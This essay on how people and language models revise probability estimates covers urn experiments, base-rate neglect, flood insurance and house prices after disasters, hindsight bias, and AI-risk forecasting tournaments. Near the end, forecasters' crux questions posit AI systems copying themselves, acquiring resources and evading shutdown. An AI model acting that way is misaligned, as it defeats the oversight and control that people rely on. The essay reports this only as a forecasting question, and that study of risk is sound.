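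Nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio of a goal or a piece of financial news, so the researchers relied on a property of Bayes' rule. Someone who follows the rule changes an estimate only after learning something, and learning reduces uncertainty. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) where p is the estimate, should fall on average by the sum of the squared changes in p. Suppose a team's chance of winning goes from 60% to 63% and back to 60%. The squared changes add up to 0.0018, but uncertainty has not fallen. A market whose estimates reverse like this too often is overreacting.

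Betting prices moved too much early in games, when the score is a weak predictor of the final result, and too little late in games. Option prices moved too much until about two weeks before the options expired, and after that they moved by the right amount or too little.

A price doesn't show what any one person believes, and the time left only roughly indicates how strong the news is. Option prices also reflect people's dislike of risk, although correcting for this made little difference. More importantly, the analysis left out the most extreme outcomes, including falls of more than about 20%, so it gives no direct evidence on how traders revise their estimates of the chance of a crash.

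### Estimates that hold and then jump

People in the card experiment had to give a new answer every time. When people are allowed to keep their old answer, they often do. Gallistel and colleagues (2014) and Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2017) showed people a long series of coloured rings drawn from a box and had them use a slider to estimate the share of one colour, which occasionally changed without warning. The Psychonomic Society's *Probability estimation* describes the resulting graphs as staircases. An estimate stayed flat over many draws and then jumped, sometimes a long way and sometimes only slightly.

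In the experiment by Gallistel and colleagues, the true share changed in jumps, and people might simply have been copying those jumps. Ricci and Gallistel (2017), in *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability*, made the share change smoothly, but every participant still moved the slider in steps. Some left it alone for more than 100 draws and then moved it only slightly.

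Moving a slider takes more effort than leaving it, so people could have updated their estimates in steps out of laziness. Britt Lab's *How Do We Update Our Probability Estimates* (2024) describes an experiment that tested this, and many people still updated in steps. Some changed their estimate after almost every draw and others hardly ever did, even when this took extra time and effort.

Despite the long holds, the median estimate in the first two experiments stayed close to the true share over the whole range of probabilities. A hold can have very little effect on accuracy because one ring is weak evidence. If 50 of the first 100 rings are green, another green one raises the observed share from 50% to only 50.5%. Someone who ignores that ring loses almost no accuracy, provided that they account for it later.

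People ignore weak evidence here but overreact to it in the card experiment. They may let most weak evidence pass but give it too much weight when something makes them stop and answer. Neither kind of experiment tests this explanation directly.

### When the starting probability is tiny

People can also misjudge a rare event by giving too little weight to the base rate. In a problem that Kahneman and Tversky devised, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness says the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The chance that the cab was green is 41%. When Maya Bar-Hillel (1980) gave the problem to high-school graduates, only about 10% came close to this figure. The most common answer, which 36% gave, was 80%, the witness's accuracy with no adjustment for the base rate.

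This is base-rate neglect, and its effect grows as the event becomes rarer. If only 1% of the cabs were green, the correct answer would be about 4%, so an answer of 80% would be 20 times too high. To allow for this error, the model needs a second power, d, on the old odds:

new odds = (old odds)^d × (likelihood ratio)^b

When d is below 1, old odds of 1 to 9,999 count as less extreme than they are. In Benjamin's pooled data, d was 0.60, or 0.43 in experiments that paid for accuracy. For a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a likelihood ratio of 100, different combinations of b and d give very different results:

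| Weights | b | d | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 1 in 101 |
| Underreaction to the evidence only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Base-rate neglect only | 1 | 0.60 | 1 in 3.5 |
| Both, from all the pooled experiments | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 in 101 |
| Both, from experiments that paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1 in 10 |

In the fourth row, the two errors happen to cancel out, so the person gets exactly the right answer. From a prior of 1 in a million, the same two powers would give about 1 in 1,600, when the correct answer is about 1 in 10,000. So a person can underweight the evidence and still greatly overestimate the risk.

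The model is hard to believe at such extremes, because it implies that hearing something irrelevant would raise an estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 250. Irrelevant information does move estimates in the laboratory, but by less. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) had people judge which of two boxes some beads came from. After two beads, the average estimate for the likelier box was about 70%. The experimenter then "drew" a sample of no beads, and the average fell to 67%. In an experiment by Griffin and Tversky, people started with a 90% chance that one hypothesis was true and saw six of ten draws support it. Their estimate should have risen to 95%, but the median answer was 70%.

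### Which error to expect

Benjamin thinks that whether people revise too much or too little depends on the conditions, so it is wrong to ask which they do in general. They usually revise too little, but he lists three exceptions. People overreact when each draw is weak evidence because the two urns are nearly alike. They may also overreact when the evidence agrees with what they already believe, or when the prior is extreme and the evidence points the other way.

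An accident at a supposedly safe plant meets the last condition, but it is also strong evidence, which people tend to underweight. The findings therefore don't show whether people will overreact or underreact overall. A year without an accident is weak evidence that agrees with a low estimate, so the first two exceptions suggest that people will find it too reassuring. Base-rate neglect has the opposite effect because it raises low estimates. Benjamin suspects that base-rate neglect has the stronger effect when priors are extreme, but he knows of no study that tests how it interacts with the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing view.

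Few experiments use priors below 1%, the range that matters most for catastrophes. The most extreme base rate in Benjamin's discussion of base-rate neglect is 1%, from a version of the cab problem. Applying the fitted powers to a prior of 1 in 10,000 means extrapolating far beyond the data used to estimate them.

The effect of a base rate also depends on whether people think it is relevant. They neglected it much less when they read that blue cabs were involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents, a figure that suggests blue cabs are more dangerous. Kahneman and Tversky asked people how likely it was that someone chosen at random from a group of engineers and lawyers was an engineer. People used the base rate correctly when they had no description of the person. When they were given a description meant to be useless, many answered 50%, whatever the mix of professions, though later studies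 did not always find this.

How much people revise an estimate also depends on how confident they are in the base rate. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people saw a grid of 100 black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. The computer then picked one square and gave a clue to its colour that was right 60% or 80% of the time. People who had longer to look were more confident about the share of white squares, and they gave the clue less weight.

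The firmness of an estimate should affect how much people revise it when the evidence is about the rate itself, as it was for the two people with estimates of 1 in 100. But the clue in this experiment was about one square, so only the best estimate of the share should have mattered. People seem to treat a firm estimate as a reason to revise less even when it isn't one.

### Revising a food risk

People often seem more sensible outside urn experiments. In *Dinner with Bayes*, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2015) asked 1,003 French fish eaters how likely it was that fish would be the cause if they got food poisoning in the next year. The average answer was 32%. The participants then read that fish caused 16% of French cases, along with information about how much fish people ate and how they prepared it. The average fell to 23%, and the median from 25% to 16%.

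Only 175 people revised their answer in a way inconsistent with Bayes' rule, for example by moving away from the 16% figure when their own fish consumption gave them no reason to. Another 186 did not change their answer, which the researchers counted as consistent because a person may have good grounds for ignoring an average. The other 642 people, or 64%, changed their answer in a direction that made sense.

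This test is weaker than the urn experiments because it checks only the direction of a change, not its size. Also, 16% is not a small probability. The yearly chance of getting food poisoning from fish in France was about 6 in 10,000, but participants didn't have to revise an estimate of it. The study shows that most people can make reasonable use of a relevant statistic, but it doesn't show that they would do so for a rare catastrophe.

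### Treating a surprise as noise

People in these experiments may also doubt what the researchers tell them. In *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) work out how someone should revise their estimate if the stated probabilities might be wrong. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio between the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis, so making the evidence ten times rarer under every hypothesis doesn't change the result, but it does matter to someone who doubts the stated probabilities. For example, if an acquaintance from work emails to ask for money, the request is so unlikely from either an honest or a dishonest colleague that the best explanation may be a scam by a stranger.

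Suppose a plant's alarm is said to have a 1 in 10 chance of going off on a given day if a valve is faulty and a 1 in 1,000 chance if the valve is sound. The likelihood ratio is 100. An inspector thinks there is a 5% chance that this description is wrong and that the alarm has a 1 in 2 chance of going off each day whether or not the valve is faulty, which lowers the inspector's ratio to 4.6. If the stated chances were ten times smaller, at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the stated ratio would still be 100, but the inspector's would fall to 1.4. The alarm would then raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 that the valve is faulty to only about 1 in 7,300.

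The inspector has followed Bayes' rule, though to an observer this looks like severe underreaction to strong evidence. The rarer a warning is supposed to be, the more likely it is that something is wrong with the alarm. The same reasoning led Ord and colleagues to distrust very small numbers in safety reports, but here it makes people calmer. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which people's answers changed when the evidence became rarer under both hypotheses, as they would if people had such doubts.

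Doubt could also produce very large revisions. In a theory by Pietro Ortoleva (2012), people who observe something sufficiently unlikely reconsider their prior and may replace it. After a surprising event, one person might distrust the instrument's reading while another abandons their whole view of the risk. Judging which of them is wrong requires knowing how reliable the instrument is.

### Whether language models revise correctly

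In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran similar tests on AI language models. They made up classes of proteins and laboratory tests with known error rates so that they could calculate the correct probabilities. Models that answered without a reasoning step generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten test results. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer even on problems with no exact formula.

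*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared GPT-4o's and Claude's answers with those Bayes' rule gives from the models' own stated inputs, and found that both models came close. In another part of the work, though, 75% of GPT-4o's final probabilities and 89% of Claude's were at least 95%, which leaves little room to detect an error.

Models do less well when they have to judge for themselves how strong the evidence is. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), every model overreacted to incoming data, and the first revision seems to have overwritten most of the prior. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that models estimating a patient's risk of needing a ventilator reacted more to signs of decline than to equally strong signs of improvement. With strong evidence,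 they reacted more to decline in 67% of cases and more to improvement in 27%. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models revised their estimates roughly correctly early in games with hidden information but did worse as the games went on.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave 15 model set-ups a single sentence that made a statement more or less likely. All 15 revised their estimates in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the revision was clearly smaller when the prompt presented the sentence as something "someone said". As in the French food survey, nobody had worked out how large the revisions should be, so the test could check only their direction.

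## What people learn from a disaster and how soon they forget it

Experimenters can control the strength of the evidence they show people, but they rarely study events as uncommon as a severe flood. House sales and insurance records give some idea of how people respond to real disasters. Kousky and colleagues proposed that people overreact when something they had never considered happens for the first time, and underreact when a familiar disaster happens again. They sort risks by whether the event has happened before and whether people think about it:

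| | People don't think about it | People think about it |
|---|---|---|
| Has not happened | Virgin risk: a car crashing into the living room | Contemplated risk: a heart attack, for someone who has never had one |
| Has happened | Neglected risk: an asteroid exploding over land, as one did over Siberia about a century ago | Experienced risk: flu or a minor car accident |

The conjecture covers only virgin and experienced risks. In an example invented by Kousky and colleagues, people raise their estimate of a risk from 0.01% to 5% after an unforeseen event, when they should raise it only to 1%.

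One proposed cause is that people attach special importance to zero. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber revolver than to remove one of two bullets, although either change reduces the chance of death by 1 in 6. Similarly, a rise from 0 to 0.1% may seem large and a rise from 5% to 5.1% trivial. But the revolver example doesn't show that people misjudge a probability, because it is about what they would pay when they know the exact odds.

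Kousky and colleagues also point to how easily examples come to mind. A first disaster gives people a vivid example where they had none, while a third adds little. People may treat a familiar risk as though long records had already established how often it occurs. That is reasonable for car accidents, but not for large floods, even on a river with two centuries of data.

A strong reaction to a first disaster isn't necessarily an error, because people have little earlier evidence to weigh against it.

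### House prices in St. Louis after the flood of 1993

The main evidence for the conjecture comes from *Learning from Extreme Events* (Kousky 2010), which used all sales of single-family homes in St. Louis County, Missouri, between 1979 and 2006. Kousky compared repeated sales of the same homes so lasting differences between houses would not distort the results.

In 1993 the Missouri and the Mississippi flooded the county's 100-year floodplains, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year, and many of its 500-year floodplains, where the chance is lower but at least 0.2%. Sellers in the 100-year floodplains had to tell buyers about the risk, and buyers with a mortgage had to have flood insurance. Neither rule applied in the 500-year floodplains, which had not flooded in the years before 1993. Kousky and colleagues therefore treat flooding as an experienced risk in the 100-year floodplains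 and a virgin risk in the 500-year ones.

After the flood, home prices fell by 2% to 5% in the 500-year floodplains, whether or not the homes had flooded. Prices in the 100-year floodplains did not change significantly. Kousky and colleagues argue that they should have changed, because the records were short, the risk was rising and the flood was much worse than any before it.

The method from the first section gives a rough idea of how far prices should have moved. Suppose that buyers' beliefs rest on the equivalent of 200 years of records, with two floods at the level of the 100-year floodplain and 0.4 of a flood at the higher level. One more flood changes the estimates as follows:

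| Floodplain | Before the flood | After the flood | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 67 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 500-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 144 | 0.5 percentage points |

Adding 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a flood is a much larger proportional increase in the 500-year floodplain, but it adds the same expected loss in both floodplains if a flood does equal damage. If buyers discount future costs at 5% a year, a permanent yearly cost lowers the price of a house by 20 times that cost, so the added risk lowers the price by 10% of the cost of a flood. If a flood costs the owner between 20% and 50% of the price of the house, prices should fall by 2% to 5% in both floodplains.

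That is the fall Kousky found in the 500-year floodplains, so on these assumptions buyers there reacted by about the right amount. The St. Louis results are better evidence that buyers underreacted to a familiar risk than that they overreacted to a new one.

Even the evidence of underreaction has other explanations. Prices in the 100-year floodplains may have stayed the same after the flood because they already reflected the risk. *Flood Risk and Salience* (Bakkensen, Ding and Ma, 2018) cites a study by Posey and Rogers that found an 8.6% price premium for homes at low risk of flooding in St. Louis County. But an existing discount explains the lack of change only if buyers learned nothing new from the flood.

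Insurance may be a better explanation. The federal program that sells almost all US flood insurance does not raise a home's premium after a flood. A buyer who is required to have insurance can think floods have become more likely and still expect to pay the same premium, so the home's price need not fall much. But coverage is limited, and owners still bear the disruption of a flood.

The measured effect on prices also depends on which homes are compared. Prices of all homes in towns on the flooded rivers fell by 6% to 10% relative to those in the interior of the county. Many floodplain homes are presumably in those towns, so the result for the 100-year floodplains probably means that prices there fell no further than in the towns as a whole. The fall across the towns might reflect fear of floods, but also damage to local roads and businesses.

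### Flood insurance after a flood

Homeowners in the United States decide each year whether to keep their flood insurance, so researchers can track their response for years after a flood. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared insurance purchases with the dates of floods that the president had declared disasters. In communities that flooded between 1990 and 2007, the number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its earlier level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

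The rise was about the same after costly floods as after less costly ones. It also happened again when another flood hit the same community, which counts against the idea that people barely react to a familiar disaster. The median county had three of these floods in 18 years, so they were familiar there, although any one house was much less likely to flood.

Gallagher compared two models of how residents might estimate the chance of a flood. In both, the estimate is

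(weighted number of floods + a) / (weighted number of years + a + b)

Here a and b describe what residents believed before they had any records. Every year has a weight of 1 if residents remember everything, but if they forget, a year's weight shrinks by a fixed proportion with each year that passes.

Suppose a town has had three floods in 60 years and then has another. For simplicity, set a and b to zero. One resident remembers everything, and another gives each year 10% less weight with every year that passes, which leaves a memory worth about ten years. If both start at 5%, their estimates change as follows:

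| Time | Full memory | Fading memory |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Year of the flood | 6.6% | 14.5% |
| 5 quiet years later | 6.1% | 8.6% |
| 10 quiet years later | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| 20 quiet years later | 4.9% | 1.8% |

A forgetful resident overreacts to a disaster at first and later becomes complacent. Both errors come from relying on too little evidence, much as people do when they sample a gamble only a few times.

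The model with forgetting fitted much better than the model with full memory, which could not match both the size of the jump in insurance and the speed of its decline. Giving less weight to old floods would be sensible if the flood rate were changing, but Gallagher found no sign that floods in one year made floods in the next more or less likely, and few official flood maps had changed since they were first drawn.

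Insurance could jump after a flood and then fall back even if no resident forgot the flood, because people who move in later may never have heard of it. On average, about 5.5% of a county's residents were new arrivals each year, and a model in which people know only about floods since they moved in could also fit the data. Insurance did fall back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones. But this explanation also predicts a larger jump after a flood in counties with many new arrivals, and those counties did not have one.

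### Floods on television

People also bought insurance after floods that had not reached them. In communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded area, purchases rose by about 3%, a third of the rise in flooded communities. Stations in markets with a major flood broadcast more than three times as many flood stories as those in markets without one.

Distance made no difference within a television market, even though some markets are as large as the one around Minneapolis, which stretches more than 400 miles. People also didn't respond more when the flooded county had a flood history like their own, which should have made the news more relevant. This resembles how people overreact to weak evidence in card experiments. But some of these viewers may have been underinsured beforehand, so an irrelevant flood could have prompted a sensible purchase.

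### Insurance that the government required

Some people buy flood insurance after a disaster because the government requires it of households in high-risk areas that accept federal disaster grants. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* (Kousky, 2017) found that on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts from 2001 to 2010, a hurricane raised flood insurance purchases by 7.2% the next year, an effect that disappeared within three years. Once Kousky accounted for policies that aid recipients had to buy, the rise was only 1.5%.

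Much of what looks like learning and forgetting may therefore be people obeying a rule until it expires. The rule cannot easily explain the 3% rise in towns where people saw floods only on television, because people outside the disaster area could not get the grants. That rise is better evidence that attention or beliefs changed.

*Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025) separates required from voluntary flood insurance after Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in October 2012. The working-paper version, *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (2024), reports that 87% of buildings in the official 100-year flood zone flooded. Insurance purchases there rose sharply the next year, but the increase had disappeared about three years later. Special group policies that came with federal aid and lasted three years made up between 50% and 70% of the increase.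 When these policies ended, owners would have had to switch to much more expensive ones, and most dropped their cover.

Sandy flooded 32% of buildings within 250 metres outside the zone, many of them probably for the first time. No rule required these owners to insure. In areas where most buildings were in this band, there were about 26 policies for every 100 houses before Sandy. That number rose by about 17 afterwards and stayed near the higher level until at least 2021, when the data ended.

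This fits the idea that people learn more from a first flood than from a repeated one. But it doesn't show overreaction, because owners just outside the zone seem to have been underinsured before the storm. It also shows that a lesson can last nine years, which is longer than we would expect if people generally tended to forget. Price may explain part of the difference, since nearly all the new policies outside the zone were a type that cost only about $400 a year. Two owners could have the same estimate of the risk, yet one might keep a cheap policy while the other drops an expensive one.

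Hopkins and Hyde (2026), in *How do risk perceptions change with new information?*, surveyed 815 residents of flood-prone coastal counties in the southeastern United States, including 436 whom they questioned both before and after the 2018 hurricane season. Concern rose in counties that flooded. It also rose more among people who had experienced a flood before the first survey than among those who had not.

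Kousky and colleagues' conjecture would suggest the opposite. Hopkins and Hyde think people may learn from a flood only gradually, so an earlier flood was still raising their concern. If so, a researcher who measured beliefs soon after a disaster would mistake slow learning for a failure to learn. However, people can become more worried about floods without thinking one is more likely.

### When discounts fade and homes escape

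House prices often recover from floods, too. Bakkensen and colleagues review two studies that found this. In Dougherty County, Georgia, the extra discount on homes in the 100-year floodplain disappeared four to six years after a 1994 flood. In Pitt County, North Carolina, prices in flood-prone areas fell by 6% to 20% after Hurricanes Fran and Floyd, but the effect disappeared in five or six years.

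The Wharton Risk Center's *Seeing is Believing?* likewise found that price reductions in flooded areas vanished after about six years, and it found no significant reduction for floodplain homes that had stayed dry. Investment in protection can also rise only briefly. According to *The effects of extreme weather events on self-protection investments*, homeowners in Arkansas applied for far more tornado-shelter rebates after a nearby tornado, but the increase was short and local.

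In some places, a near miss has raised the prices of the spared homes relative to others. Hennighausen and Suter (2020), in *Flood Risk Perception in the Housing Market*, used a map of a severe Colorado flood to separate homes in the 100-year floodplain that flooded from those that did not. The flooded homes lost value, while the dry ones gained relative to comparable property.

Buyers may have concluded that a house was safe when it had stayed dry only by luck. But staying dry can be evidence of safety, because flood maps are imprecise. Suppose a buyer thinks a house is equally likely to stand on low ground, where a severe flood has a 90% chance of reaching it, or on slightly higher ground, where the chance is 30%. A house on the higher ground is seven times as likely to stay dry (70% against 10%). If the house stays dry in a severe flood, the probability that it is on low ground therefore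 falls from 50% to 12.5%, and the chance that the next severe flood will reach it falls from 60% to about 38%.

People might also learn from the same flood that severe floods are more common than they thought. If the estimated yearly chance of a severe flood doubles from 1% to 2%, the estimated risk to the dry house rises from 0.6% to about 0.75%, despite the reassuring evidence about its position. An increase in the house's relative price could therefore be correct even if the house is riskier than buyers had believed.

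Near misses by hurricanes lowered home prices in Florida. Bakkensen and colleagues studied counties next to those that hurricanes damaged in 2004 and 2005. Homes in high-risk flood zones there lost about 8% of their value, after allowing for price changes in safer zones and in counties farther away. These results do not contradict those from Colorado, because when a hurricane misses a whole county, residents learn little about which houses would have stayed dry, but they do see what a storm could do.

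### From prices to beliefs

House prices may fall after a flood because buyers think another one is more likely, because they have started paying attention to a risk they already knew about, or because different people are now buying. Bakkensen and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data. A flood can also lower a home's value by damaging it, and can leave local people with less money to spend on houses or insurance.

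Gibson and Mullins (2020), in *Climate Risk and Beliefs in New York Floodplains*, used New York house sales from 2003 to 2017 to estimate how much beliefs about flood risk had changed. That period included Hurricane Sandy and the release of new draft flood maps. Prices fell by 5% to 7% for homes with average flooding, and by 11% for homes that escaped Sandy but that the new maps placed in the floodplain. The researchers found no evidence that a change in the kinds of people buying explained these results.

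They then used insurance premiums and assumptions about how much people dislike risk to split the price changes into two parts, higher expected premiums and changed beliefs. They estimated that even minimal flooding during Sandy raised buyers' estimate of the yearly chance of a flood by 0.13 percentage points, and that the new maps raised it by 0.27 points for homes that had stayed dry. At the 5% discount rate used above, an extra 0.27 points would lower prices by only 5.4%, even if every flood destroyed the property's entire value. The rest of the 11% fall must come from higher premiums, dislike of risk or something else. Anyone who attributed the whole fall to expected flood losses would greatly overestimate how much beliefs had changed.

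Other evidence on maps is less clear. Petkov and Ortega found no sign that the same draft maps increased insurance purchases. In the survey by Hopkins and Hyde, looking at flood maps lowered people's estimates of the ten-year risk to their own homes by an average of 38%. Some may have been reassured to find their homes outside the marked zone, although Sandy flooded many New York buildings outside it.

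### Misremembering the old estimate

To learn from a surprise, people need to remember that it surprised them. In an experiment Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in the early 1800s. Some learned how it ended and others did not. When asked how probable each possible outcome had been, those who knew the ending gave it a much higher probability than those who didn't. This is hindsight bias, and people are often unaware that knowing the outcome has affected their answer.

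People can partly correct their hindsight bias when told to, but they need a reason to do so. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged the actual outcome with hindsight gave it an average probability of 59%. When they were later told to judge it from foresight, the average fell to 49%. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people's memories of their own expectations shifted toward what had happened, even though they rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. So people can misremember their old estimate without thinking that they "knew it all along".

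After a disaster, recollection bias makes people believe that their estimate of the risk was always as high as it is now. *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2005) illustrates the correct revision with someone who, on little evidence, puts the chance of an attack in a given month at about 1 in 200. One attack should raise that estimate to about 1 in 19. Someone who then remembers having always believed 1 in 19 will not notice that the earlier estimate was too low or ask why.

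Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed Harvard and Wharton School students, and more than two-thirds said their estimate of the terrorism risk was no higher than it had been before the attacks of September 2001. Kousky and colleagues say these students recalled a higher risk before the attacks, but the figure also includes students who recalled the same risk.

No known survey from before the attacks shows what people really believed at the time, so Viscusi and Zeckhauser looked for indirect evidence. Chicago's airports had paid $125,000 for $750 million of insurance before the attacks. Afterwards they paid $6.9 million for $150 million, about 276 times as much per dollar of cover. Insurers may have raised prices partly because they had less money to risk, but such a large increase is hard to explain if nobody thought the danger had grown.

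The result also held beyond students. In *Recollection Bias and Its Underpinnings*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2017) surveyed more than 900 American adults about attacks using aircraft and attacks in public places. Over 60% said the risk of an aircraft attack was no higher than they remembered believing before September 2001. A similar share said the risk of an attack in a public place was no higher than they remembered believing before the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Four-fifths of respondents gave at least one of these answers.

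Some of them may have been right, because airport security had improved and the United States had attacked the groups responsible. Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that these changes could outweigh what the attacks had shown about the risk. They calculate that even 15 years without another attack should have lowered the estimate only slightly.

Their survey cannot show whether people had revised their estimates too little or misremembered a low earlier estimate as a high one. The difference matters because only people who revised too little need to change their current estimate. Either way, among people who perceived the same current risk, those who thought it had not risen were less likely to support measures against terrorism, such as surveillance cameras in public places.

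## Whether forecasters revise their estimates of AI catastrophe

People who study AI disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is a low-probability risk. Some put the chance at 1 in a million and others at more than 1 in 2, and only estimates below about 1 in 100 count as small probabilities. Even people who give low estimates may object to calling a 1% risk low. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, quote a sceptical forecaster who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

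The estimates differ partly because people answer different questions. The highest group estimates below come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed people who chose to attend a talk about the danger.

| Group | Date | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
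| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Sceptics in a follow-up project | May 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants in that project | May 2023 | The same | 20% |
| AI researchers in a survey | Late 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time limit | 5% |
| Audience at Harvard, before the talk | March 2026 | The same, if companies develop AI largely unimpeded | 40–60% |
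| The same audience, after the talk | March 2026 | The same | 60–80% |

The follow-up project defined existential catastrophe unusually strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026).

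The forecasters discussed below all had to give a single number, which may also be the wrong way to express such a risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the problem to a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. The paper argues that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance of this kind, which a range describes better than a single number.

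### Four months of debate in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected people's forecasts before and after they debated, so it did not rely on their memory of old estimates, as surveys after a disaster do. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, and could revise their forecasts after the discussion. Later stages brought superforecasters and experts together. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

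The organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. These bonuses gave everyone a reason to share good arguments and understand the other side.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. At the end, the median AI expert still put the odds of extinction caused by AI about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, compared with 2.13% for superforecasters.

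In comments on the institute's announcement, several participants blamed the format. One said he spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waited more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another had changed his mind in many conversations but doubted that he had ever done so in a comment thread. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

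### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and closer contact, using an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them.

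The sceptics read a series of essays on the case for worry and put questions to outside specialists. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Rosenberg and colleagues give these estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100:

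| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the concerned group's odds were 1 to 4 and the sceptics' about 1 to 830, a difference of about 200-fold, down from more than 300-fold at the start. This narrowing may overstate the project's success, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one of the six cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

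The sceptics' estimates also differed from one another by more than the two groups' medians did. Their final estimates ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 50 (2%), a 20,000-fold range. The most worried sceptic was much closer to the least worried member of the concerned group, at 2.4%, than to the least worried sceptic. People distinguish tiny probabilities poorly, so some of the range among sceptics may reflect how they translate "very unlikely" into a number.

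*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, covers two studies. Neither group changed its long-term estimates, according to the abstract on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page.

### Choosing the questions that might change minds

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the best into precise questions. Participants spent around ten minutes on each question, except for four on which they spent about an hour each.

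For each crux, people gave the chance that it would come true and their estimate of catastrophe if it did. The researchers inferred the estimate for the opposite case. They could do this because the two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to the present one. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown. That would raise her estimate to 28%, and its absence would lower it to 15.7%:

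0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

If the average came to 25%, Alice would already expect to be more worried later, and she should be more worried now.

A useful crux has a fair chance of coming true and makes a large difference if it does. To combine the two, the researchers used a logarithmic measure of how far an estimate moves, so that going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than going from 15% to 15.1%. If p is the present estimate and q the new one, the size of the move is

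D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of a crux is the average of D over its two possible answers, weighted by the probability of each answer. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's crux is worth about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth about 0.217, so her crux is worth about 2% of perfect knowledge. That percentage was typical of the better questions for the concerned group. When the researchers picked each person's best crux, the median value was 5.3% of perfect knowledge for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

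Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

The crux that would close the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. For one fairly typical pair, whom the researchers called Blake and Yael, the numbers were as follows:

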